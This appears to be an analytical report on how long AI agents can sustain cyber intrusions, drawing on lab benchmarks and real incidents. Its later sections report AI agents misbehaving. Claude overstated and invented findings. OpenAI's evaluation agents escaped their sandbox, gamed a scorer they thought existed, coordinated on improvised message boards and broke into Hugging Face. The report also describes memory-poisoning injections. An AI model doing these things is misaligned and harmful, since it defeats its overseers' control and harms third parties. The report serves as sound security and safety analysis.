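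AISI's records of how far each run got cannot show why a run stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh stage and then stalled. AISI could not say whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next stage or the ability to plan and act over a long operation. To tell these apart, testers could start agents at the stage where others got stuck, with a correct account of everything so far. Agents that then got through would have the skill, so their difficulty would be with the long operation.

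GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them without a provider that could cut off access. Kimi K3 completed the full range only once, and UK AISI and CAISI rated its cyber abilities significantly below those of the strongest recent models. But that completion came three months after AISI first reported one by any model.

### Human time and tokens

AISI also finds that the longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs. AISI compared the two for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The pattern fits a power law:

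tokens = c × (human time)^a

Here c is a constant, and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task doubles the tokens it needs if a is 1.0, and raises them by about 60% if a is 0.7.

AISI adds in a footnote that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a week of work. These figures grow faster than the power law implies. With an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, going from an hour to a 40-hour working week should multiply the tokens by 13 to 40. The footnote's thousandfold increase would need an exponent of almost 1.9. Even if the week is counted as 168 hours, the power law gives a factor of at most 168.

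Token use would grow in proportion to task length, an exponent of 1.0, if a one-minute task took 400,000 tokens, a one-hour task 25 million and a 40-hour task a billion. But 25 million tokens for a one-hour task is far more than AISI's own tests show. Mythos Preview solved all six narrow tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, with at most 2.5 million tokens each. On The Last Ones, which takes about 20 hours, models needed at least 30 million.

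Starting from The Last Ones, the power law gives roughly 50 to 60 million tokens for an attack that takes a person 40 hours, and 130 to 240 million for one that takes four working weeks. If these estimates are even roughly right, the number of tokens needed limits long intrusions much less than a figure in the billions would suggest.

These estimates are probably too low for an attacker who needs reliable success, because AISI's relation uses the run that took the fewest tokens on each task, which may have been a lucky one. The horizon estimates give a rough idea of how many more tokens reliability requires. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the 80% horizon seven times longer. This implies that the tokens needed grow with task length to the power of about 1.5, so an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour task would take about 250 million tokens if the trend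 continued. That is four or five times the estimate from the lowest-token runs, but still well short of billions. Given the problems with the horizon estimates, only the order of magnitude deserves any weight.

AISI's data may also be biased. A task that no agent solved within the cap has no successful run, so it drops out of the data. Long tasks are the most likely to drop out, which would make the relation look flatter than it is. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. When it published these figures, it described the paper behind the relation as forthcoming. McFadyen and colleagues' paper covers a separate question, how budgets affect success.

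### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent can use a larger token budget for one longer attempt or for more attempts. A longer attempt gives the agent more time to explore and to notice and fix mistakes. With several attempts, only one has to succeed.

On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total number of tokens. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On two software benchmarks and a mathematics one, it raised scores by only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was near the largest they tested. With smaller budgets, a single long attempt did better. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on the mathematics benchmark three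 of them did worse with ten attempts than with one.

An intrusion resembles the software tasks more than the exam, because each action builds on the results of earlier ones. If the same pattern holds, an attacker with a fixed budget should usually prefer a few long runs to many short ones. Parallel attempts on one real network would also be less independent than in these tests, since a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the others less likely to succeed. An attacker with many possible victims is an exception, because they can make one attempt on each and don't mind which succeeds.

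Extra tokens help more when the agent learns whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro and the medical and mathematics tests, at least 92% of the failed runs without this feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Very few ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would have made little difference.

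Hacking tasks often supply some of this feedback themselves. An agent can see whether a password works, for example, and in AISI's tests the agents also learned when they had succeeded. AISI suspects that such feedback makes the gains from extra computing strongest in fields such as code, cyber and mathematics, and that the gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. But an intruder gets no clear signal about some of the things it most needs to know, such as whether a defender has noticed it or whether it has found the data it was sent for.

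Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at small budgets because few if any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. An attacker who wants the most successes for a given sum would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest, even if some of the runs might still have succeeded.

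### Weeks of programming with tests to check the work

The longest well-documented runs come from programming. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. They can run the original, read its documentation and test their own version as often as they like. To pass, the new program must give exactly the same output as the original in hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agents never see. The harness uses compaction.

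Epoch's budgets are far above AISI's. The original study allowed up to a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. Epoch AI says its current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours. Epoch estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job without AI help. Epoch considers the best versions near-perfect, but they failed one of 2,001 tests and so don't count as complete solutions under its rule. An agent worked on another of the largest programs for 19 days without human intervention. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

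These results are strong evidence against the claim that a limited context window prevents agents from working for weeks. Each attempt had a budget about a thousand times the size of a million-token window, and the agents still made progress. An agent kept working for 19 days, but that does not show that it got the program right. The models may also have seen the original code during training. However, agents succeeded on some programs that Epoch's memorisation check did not flag and failed on some that it did, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the results.

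Agents can use very large token budgets and still fail most of the time. AI Engineer published a talk about another benchmark, of project-sized programming tasks. The best agent had solved 26% of them when the talk was recorded. Attempts averaged 31 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million.

MirrorCode also suits long runs about as well as any task could. The original program never changes, and the agent can run it on any input to see what it does. The agent can find most of its mistakes by running the tests and can repair almost any of them. Its progress is saved in the code, so a bad summary loses little, as in the software repairs that agents resumed from saved files. A real intrusion offers these advantages to a much lesser degree.

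### What the ranges leave out

The ranges share some of these advantages. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The builders planted vulnerabilities in them, and the agent starts with network access. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

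The missing alarms may matter most when measuring the effect of token budgets. If nobody is watching, an agent can keep trying and failing until its tokens run out, so a bigger budget gives it more attempts. Against an alert defender, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens could help much less, or even hurt if the extra attempts mainly set off more alarms. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time response, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

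The ranges are also short. The Last Ones represents 20 hours of expert work, while Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* puts a complete offensive operation at weeks or months. An operation with five phases, each as hard as The Last Ones, would represent 100 hours of expert work, or two and a half working weeks. With the newer Mythos Preview's success rate of 60% on each phase, an agent would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6^5) if the phases were independent, though they probably would not be.

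Some features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. AISI uses a simple harness, and with a better one, agents might finish The Last Ones more often or with fewer tokens. AISI's range results also cover only models released by July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

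## Studies of penetration-testing agents that lose track of the network

AISI's ranges show the stage at which an agent stalls, but not why. Researchers who build and test penetration-testing agents have looked for the reason in the agents' logs, and they often conclude that the agent had a wrong picture of the network. For example, it may still treat a password as valid after the owner has changed it.

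The widest collection of such evidence is the review of 111 studies. According to Help Net Security, five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, took experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and asked which capabilities an agent needs to carry an authorised test through every stage. Agents repeatedly make errors such as acting on outdated or misfiled information, and they pass these errors on to other tools and to the agents they work with. The reviewers attribute most failures in lateral movement, the step from one machine to another inside a network, to an outdated picture of the network, though Help Net Security gives no figure for this.

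The reviewers acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They used ChatGPT to choose search terms, find and screen studies, and extract data, while people checked the output and decided what to accept. They did not keep the exact searches they ran, the number of results from each database, or a full record of which studies they excluded and where they disagreed. As a result, nobody can repeat the search or check whether it favoured studies that report a particular kind of failure.

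The evidence on long campaigns is also thin. Most of the studies used hacking contests, deliberately vulnerable applications or cyber ranges, though one compared agents with human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Only five of the 111 studies dealt with persistence, or keeping access over time, which a campaign of weeks depends on. The review also draws on PentestEval and Incalmo, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence.

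### Why a complete record can still be false

An agent with a million-token context window and perfect recall could keep notes on every machine in a network of 8,000. At 50 tokens per machine, the notes would take up 400,000 tokens.

Suppose each fact in those notes has a 1% chance of becoming false each day, because someone changes a password or moves a server. After 14 days, the median stay in Mandiant's figures, 13% of the facts are false. A plan that depends on five of them has about an even chance of all five still being true (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). After 122 days, the median for espionage, 71% of the facts are false. The 1% rate is invented, and real changes come in bunches, such as when an administrator resets many passwords at once. A larger context window would not improve these numbers, because the notes were true when the agent wrote them and the network changed afterwards.

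An agent that rechecks the five facts just before acting removes nearly all of this risk, but this takes five more actions, any of which a defender may notice.

An agent's notes can also be false from the start. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that, without a clear sign of success, agents from the second half of 2025 tended to claim weaknesses that did not exist. Scores on capture-the-flag tests probably hide some of this error, because those tests give a clear sign of success and real networks seldom do.

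A defender can also make an attacking agent's notes false on purpose. *AgentTrap* (2026) explains that the agent has to infer the state of its target mainly from the responses it receives, which the defender can control without access to the agent's model or instructions. False information can then persist in the agent's external memory. One study in the 111-study review found that content on a web page could plant instructions in a web agent's long-term memory, where they carried over into later sessions and other sites.

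Most laboratory networks change little while an agent works on them, so much of the outdated information in the reviewed studies probably came from the agents' own changes to the network or from mistakes in recording it. Such errors should be more common on a real network that other people keep changing.

### How many failures come from lost state

Saying that agents lose track of the network does not show that this is why they fail. For example, the paper on PentestEval, the benchmark behind the 31% figure, does not describe agents that score highly on each stage and then fail over the whole sequence. *From Capability to Assurance* presents it as such a case, and the 111-study review uses the figure in much the same way.

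*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided a test of a web application into stages and gave nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, the correct output of the preceding stage. The models still did badly at most stages. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement with human experts, they averaged 0.29 for finding the target's weaknesses and 0.25 for choosing which to try next. Only 26% of the attacks they wrote worked. They did better at discarding weaknesses that did not apply (0.55) and at repairing faulty code from its error messages (about 60%).

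To test the whole sequence, the researchers ran every AI system on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, three times in each of 12 scenarios. Two systems each succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts (31%). One was PentestGPT with a second agent in place of its usual human operator, and the other was a fixed pipeline that passes results from stage to stage. PentestAgent and VulnBot, two agents designed to work entirely on their own, succeeded in one and two attempts respectively. GPT-4o is an old model that was poor at many of the individual steps, so the 31% success rate is weak evidence that agents get lost between them.

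Yang and colleagues also replaced some of the pipeline's conclusions with correct ones from experts. Success rose from 31% to 50% when the pipeline received the right list of weaknesses, and to 67% when the experts also removed the weaknesses that did not apply and chose what to try next. The experts supplied judgement as well as facts, so a better record of the target would probably add less than the full 36 points by itself. The pipeline still failed in the remaining third of attempts, although everything up to the attack was correct, so lost state cannot explain those failures.

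In one scenario, though, lost state looks like the right diagnosis. All the systems received the same reply from the target, which revealed a hidden weakness. The pipeline added the weakness to its list and followed it up, PentestGPT turned to it only after other attempts had failed, and PentestAgent never used it. A larger context window would not have helped, since they all had the evidence.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested much newer systems. The benchmark includes eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that play no part in the attack. Six systems made three attempts at each network, with up to 500 steps and two hours per attempt. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks in an average attempt and 43.9% in at least one of three. The other five averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. The 31.7% is close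 to PentestEval's 31% only by coincidence, as the tasks and models have little in common.

Liu and colleagues examined representative failures but did not count them by cause. The agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. In one case, they took over a server but did not search it thoroughly for information that would have led them further. This failure differs from losing track of the network because the agents never collected the information.

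The researchers repeated the tests with a map of the network in the agent's instructions, which should help an agent that struggles to keep track of the network itself, but several agents improved little. More concrete hints about the weaknesses helped more clearly and brought GPT-5.5 to 46.3%. Although a map provided at the start is not the same as an accurate record of what has happened since, the result suggests that these agents had more trouble finding a way forward than remembering the layout.

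Time limits probably explain some of the failures too. Attempts with GLM-5.1 averaged 111 of the 120 minutes allowed, so many must have ended at or near the limit. Some machines in the benchmark restart periodically, which can remove an agent's access and would expose poor tracking. The failure analysis does not include how often these restarts ended an attempt.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closest to directly measuring how agents lose track of a network's state. Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents, with simulated employees and with monitoring tools that respond to the agent. It records how often a model assumes a change of state that is impossible or never happened, and how the quality of the model's decisions changes as the context window fills. These two measurements could help separate errors caused by a false record of the network from errors caused by an overloaded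 context window. But the scenarios are private, the published description includes no scores or model names, and Irregular says its measurement of state-tracking is still coarse.

None of the three benchmarks includes a figure for the share of failures caused by the agent losing track of the network's state. Testers should be able to measure this in a simulated network, where they know the true state at every step. They could compare that state with the agent's notes and mark the first action that relied on a false entry, then correct the entry and see whether the agent succeeds.

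### Handing the task to a fresh agent

If agents get confused because their history is cluttered, a fresh agent with a short account of the situation should do better. Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues tested this idea in *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

One version of the agent kept its full history. The other periodically handed its work over to a new agent along with written summaries of the progress so far, which is a form of compaction. The agent chose when to make some of these handovers, but 72% happened automatically when the context passed 30,000 tokens. Both versions used GPT-5.1 Codex mini and attempted the same 11 tasks twice, with a limit of 220 steps per attempt. Each task had a single target machine with a real-world vulnerability.

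| Result | Full history | With handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run | 27.3% (3 of 11) | 36.4% (4 of 11) |
| Tasks solved at least once in two runs | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 45.5% (5 of 11) |
| Average cost per attempt | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average cost of a failed attempt | $1.31 | $0.86 |
| Average steps in a successful attempt | 82 | 102 |

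The gain in each run is one task in eleven. Over both runs, each version solved five distinct tasks, four of which both versions solved. Two equally good agents with 22 attempts each would differ by at least the total gap of two successes roughly half the time or more. Vangeli and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The 32.4% saving in average cost is more convincing because it has a clear mechanism: an agent with a short context has less to re-read at each step. The saving is largest on failed attempts, which are the longest. Successful attempts cost more with handovers, which the researchers attribute to lost detail that forces the new agent to reorient itself. That fits what Min and colleagues saw just after a summary. However, the two versions did not solve exactly the same tasks, and harder tasks may account for part of the 20 extra steps.

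Total spending per solved task was about $3.70 with the full history and $1.90 with handovers. Part of that difference comes from the handover version's two extra successes, which may be luck. If both versions had solved the same number of tasks, the saving would be 32.4%.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents run out of context, because the version with the full history probably never came close. Failed attempts with handovers used about four contexts each, at roughly 30,000 tokens or less, so the complete history of such an attempt would be around 130,000 tokens at most, about a third of the model's 400,000-token window. Vangeli and colleagues suggest that handovers may have had little to improve because the model handles long contexts well. They also set the 30,000-token trigger low so that handovers would occur in every task, and acknowledge that it may have triggered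 them too early.

The study also did not compare its method with an ordinary summary, so it cannot show whether a handover written for penetration testing is better than a general-purpose one. It used only one target machine, so it reveals little about how agents lose track of a network. An agent that moves through dozens of machines has far more to record and far more chances to record a fact under the wrong name.

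### Keeping the record outside the model

A handover summary can contain mistakes because a model writes it. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) instead stores the state of the operation in ordinary software outside the model. In tests on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, it reached at least one critical target in 37 networks, while the strongest rival did so in 3. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference cannot come from the model. Singer and colleagues mainly credit having the model choose broad tasks, such as infecting a particular machine, and leaving specialised agents to carry them out. They give the software that stores the state a supporting role.

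The gap is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two systems differ in several ways. Singer and colleagues report that the earlier systems pursued irrelevant tasks, carried out relevant ones incorrectly, managed the machines they had taken over in a fragile way, and accumulated too much context. Incalmo's design addresses all of these faults, so the comparison of 37 with 3 does not isolate the effect of better records.

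The threshold for success was also fairly low, since reaching one critical target counted even if the system missed the others. Singer and colleagues measured separately how reliably a single attempt succeeds. Their attacks relied on publicly known vulnerabilities, and successful ones took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The choice of model did not matter much. Even Haiku 3.5, a small model from Anthropic, succeeded in most of the networks when using Incalmo. This is good evidence that a harness can make up for a weak model on networks of this size. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a separate comparison of agent designs that fits this result, in which better context retention, coordination and planning greatly improved agents made of several modules.

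A structured record does not guarantee success, however. VulnBot coordinates its specialist agents through an explicit task graph, and according to the survey it completed a high share of AutoPenBench, the benchmark that Vangeli and colleagues adapted. In PentestEval, it succeeded in only two of 36 attempts. The tasks differ, and the underlying models may too, so the contrast mainly shows that a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of performance on another.

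Singer and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and several findings from 2026 suggest that newer models need less of this kind of help. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a network of about 20 machines in 6 of 10 attempts with a simple harness. Harnesses built for penetration testing also do not always add much. Liu and colleagues gave PentestGPT-V2, the agent from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, the hard cases that none of their six general-purpose systems had solved. It failed them too, because it did not search for the information it needed.

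However, 20 machines is a small network. A strong model can probably keep the state of all 20 in its context, but it might not be able to do so for 2,000. Software that stores each fact under the right machine should also become more useful as the number of facts grows, whatever the model.

Outside software does not solve the problem of a changing network, though. If a password has changed since the agent stored it, a database still returns the old one, so something has to check whether stored facts are still true. The 111-study review recommends that a separate process verify the effects of each action, so that the model that carries out an action does not also decide whether it worked. That would catch false claims of success when they occur, but not facts that become false later.

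None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how serious that second problem is. Incalmo's successful attacks took less than an hour, Liu and colleagues stopped theirs after two hours, and Vangeli and colleagues stopped theirs after 220 steps. A direct test would be to run a 2026 model on Incalmo's 40 networks, with and without the outside record, and change the networks while the model worked. The Incalmo code is public, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

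## Records of real intrusions by AI agents

Most laboratory attacks on simulated networks ended within hours and faced no defenders. Agents have also broken into real organisations, in operations that lasted for days. The accounts of these intrusions come mostly from AI developers and security companies, which have seen evidence that nobody else has seen but also have products and reputations to protect. These accounts are the only direct evidence of what stops an agent on a live network, which could be a shortage of memory or tokens, a defender, or the agent's own operator.

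### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation in which AI models did 80–90% of the tactical work. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

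The group's software divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude and collected the results. People made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the review took 5 to 20 minutes.

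In these examples, the reviews took about 3–6% as long as Claude's work. Anthropic estimates that people did more of the total effort, 10–20%, presumably because they also had to choose targets and prepare the operation. It based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It cannot see work that people did without Claude, so the AI's true share may be lower than 80–90%.

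Anthropic writes that the group's software kept track of the attack. It also writes that Claude maintained its context across sessions spanning several days, which is less precise, because a model carries nothing from one session to the next unless software supplies it. Continually updated files of results also let the group resume after interruptions and let one operator take over from another. So even in 2025, several days of work did not have to fit in one context window.

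However, the group could not rely on Claude's reports, which frequently overstated results and occasionally invented them. For example, Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claim, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Laboratory studies found the same fault. Having a person review the findings every few hours can keep a false one from spreading through the rest of the operation, so the approval points may have improved the group's records as well as its control. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewers caught an error.

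Anthropic detected the operation because the attack was sustained, and it banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. There is no sign that the group was short of computing. At the attack's peak, Claude was handling several operations per second. Anthropic gives no start date, so the operation's total length is unknown.

Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for sustained operations after the first phase met its goals. If those teams were mostly people, the agents did the fast first phase and humans did the longer work that followed.

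### Two campaigns that relied on people

The security company Trend Micro describes a group that compromised six Mexican government entities between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the group from the first break-in to movement inside the networks, and in some cases the group stole data. The campaign lasted nine days, making it one of the longest with known dates that involved an agent. The evidence comes from leaked conversations. People directed the agent, so they could keep track of earlier events themselves.

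Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an operator based in Zhuhai, China, who attacked more than 460 targets. The operator did some of the work manually and gave the rest to an agent running on a DeepSeek model.

Unit 42 recovered the log of one autonomous session from 7 May 2026. The session began with a single instruction, and Unit 42 found no further input from the operator. The agent picked a software product, failed to break into any system that used it, and concluded that the product was not worth more effort. It then compared ten families of products and chose one running on 25,209 systems in China. It sampled about 100 of those systems, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions, but none of its attacks worked. It also scanned more than 50 other systems and found no way in.

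The agent kept track of its task in this log. It remembered why it had dropped the first product and changed its plan accordingly. Unit 42 attributes the failures to the target systems, which were not configured in the way the attacks required. The autonomous part of the campaign produced no confirmed full compromise of any target.

Unit 42 suggests that the operator let the agent narrow its search, "likely to conserve AI compute". This is one of the few hints in these records that the computing budget shaped a campaign, but it is a guess. The agent sampled 100 of 25,209, about 0.4%, and might have stopped there because the first results looked poor.

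The confirmed damage came from the operator, who manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. The campaign's long effort against a single victim was also manual. The operator pursued a Malaysian government body over several days, with more care than the agent showed towards any of its targets.

The agent also exposed the whole operation when, while carrying out a command from the operator, it made the operator's entire working directory public, including its own session logs. The operator had been careful elsewhere, for example by emptying directories after use.

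### Four days in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published its findings on an attack against Taiwanese government systems. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) summarises press reports that the hackers were suspected to be Chinese and that the attack involved minimal human oversight. Dream did not attribute the attack to a specific group, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*.

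Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the campaign to 1–4 July and divides it into 12 waves, each with up to eight sub-agents working in parallel. The agents started from one government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and some of the government's IT suppliers.

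The attack came in twelve waves over four days, so if the waves did not overlap, they lasted eight hours or less on average. Perhaps no single agent had to work for longer than that. The record had to last all four days, and Dream recovered it. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes an archive of 160 megabytes in roughly 1,400 files. If all of it were plain text, at about four bytes per token, it would be 40 million tokens, enough to fill forty context windows of one million tokens each. Much of it may have been stolen data or software, so the agents' own notes were probably far smaller.

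OODA Loop reports that the agents evaluated each round of attacks and improved the next. In the GTG-1002 case, people did at least part of that checking. It is less clear who started each wave, because "minimal human oversight" could mean that a person set up the system on 1 July and left it alone, or that someone looked at the results three times a day and launched the next round. The second arrangement would give the agents much the same help that GTG-1002's operators gave Claude.

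It is also unclear why the campaign stopped. SecureWorld reports that a Taiwanese ministry says its monitoring spotted the activity in July, but this does not show that the defenders ended it. The operator may have already got what it wanted. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, the agents set up lasting access to government systems, so the intrusion may have continued after the twelfth wave.

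### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, AI agents carried out an intrusion that no human had told them to attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended route, and the search for another way to pass mostly began with agents assigned such tasks.

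OpenAI invited researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

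Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* describes a campaign of four and a half days and roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed. On his personal website, Dubach traces these figures to Hugging Face's timeline, which counts only the actions that investigators recovered. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, so the four and a half days presumably include earlier attempts. By the end, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one worker to administrative control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

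#### How the operation survived so many failures

The compounding formula r^H applies to a chain in which every step has to succeed. In the Hugging Face attack, most steps failed and the operation still advanced. The agents lost very little when an attempt failed, they could try again at once, and any one of hundreds of agents could find the way forward for all the others. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding a way forward, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The real attempts were not independent, because agents copied one another's ideas.

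This works only while failures have no consequences. According to Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, several of Hugging Face's security systems detected unusual activity, and software combined their alerts into one signal. But nobody judged it serious enough to wake the response team in time. With a faster response, many of the 17,600 actions would have given defenders a chance to end the attack.

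#### Many agents and one shared record

At the 2,000 tokens per step assumed earlier, a single agent taking all 17,600 actions would have produced a history of 35 million tokens. Split among 700 agents, the work averages about 25 actions, or 50,000 tokens, per agent. No agent needed to hold the whole attack in its context window, because each could read on the board what the others had found.

However, OpenAI gave the agents different token budgets, and some could run for many days. METR reports that the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, well beyond the million-token context windows of leading models. Most of those tokens presumably went to working on the benchmark and reading the board, and only a small part to actions aimed directly at Hugging Face.

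Individual agents did run out of tokens, but the collective worked around this. The agent that founded the board gave a file of its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer skipped the work that the notes recorded as finished and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Agents whose budgets were almost used up also agreed to try experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that the others could learn from the results.

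The board also protected the agents against memory loss. The test system sometimes reset their machines, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state. Messages it had posted to the board survived, so some agents began to save copies of their notes there.

A shared record also creates problems. By the evening of 9 July, about a day after the board began, its top-level list of entries had reached 14 megabytes. At four bytes per token, that is 3.5 million tokens, too much for an agent with a million-token window to read in full. Agents sorted some messages into separate inboxes, which helped, but the board was then no longer a single place where every agent saw everything. Agents also mistook one another's identities and acted on confident but wrong predictions of the next reset.

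The agents' most serious error was to assume that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks, but this assumption kept them from submitting it. METR found that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

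The agents could not easily test this assumption, because submitting an answer ended the run. But the episode illustrates what the laboratory studies suggested about state. The board preserved the false assumption as reliably as true discoveries and showed it to every agent that joined, so more memory would only have preserved the error for longer.

The agents did check some technical claims. On 11 July, hundreds of them moved to the Hugging Face attack only after a second agent had reproduced the first one's discovery and posted the result. They did well with claims they could test immediately, as coding agents also do.

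#### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. The agents had started at different times, and none had mentioned that their budgets would run out together. But the investigators did not examine the ends of these transcripts and do not know the cause. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, partly because the attack had not revealed anything useful about the scorer. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

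The attack shrank after the coordinators were lost, even though everything they had posted was still on the board on the morning of 12 July and other agents could have continued from it. This suggests that the shared record alone was not enough to sustain the attack, whose momentum evidently depended partly on a few long runs that nobody had replaced.

According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents from a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service. This activity on OpenAI's own network finally led the company to shut down the evaluation on 20 July.

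The agents had also been inside that network for longer than four and a half days. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator access to the same service on 26 June and kept it for nine days, until 5 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The agents lost access because their own traffic crashed the service on 4 July and OpenAI took it offline the next day, not because of any memory limit.

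Agents in OpenAI's research environment had been leaving one another messages since the middle of May, about ten weeks before the shutdown. This was not one campaign, because the agents had different tasks and OpenAI erased their messages on 6 July. Two days later, new agents had another message board running. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier board existed, so training may have preserved the habit after the messages were gone.

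In this unusual case, the agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, had a very large supply of computing, and started inside the network of the company that was supposed to contain them. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which sometimes made mistakes or adopted the attackers' point of view. METR's counts of messages and agents are more reliable than its descriptions of motives. OpenAI redacted the sizes of the token budgets, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing the attack used.

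### More autonomy, less stealth

In November 2026, Google's threat researchers and Mandiant reported on attacks by criminals and spies. Attackers now let agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions, often with open-source software written for authorised testing, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Google also reported attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses "without a human in the loop for the first time". It found signs that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. Some attackers use stolen access to AI models to run their agents.

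These findings concern stages of an intrusion, and Google's evidence for the fully automated part comes from one exposed server. Turning a newly published software fix into an attack takes a system hours or days, so it does not require keeping track for three months of which accounts on a victim's network still work.

Google also notes that current systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, although it expects them to become quieter. OpenAI's agents were also noisy, and their traffic crashed the service they were using. An agent that fails thousands of times is a poor fit for spies who want to stay undetected for months, unless it becomes much more careful.

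### Why the known campaigns lasted days

| Campaign | Length | Agents and actions | Human role | Record of progress | What ended or exposed it |
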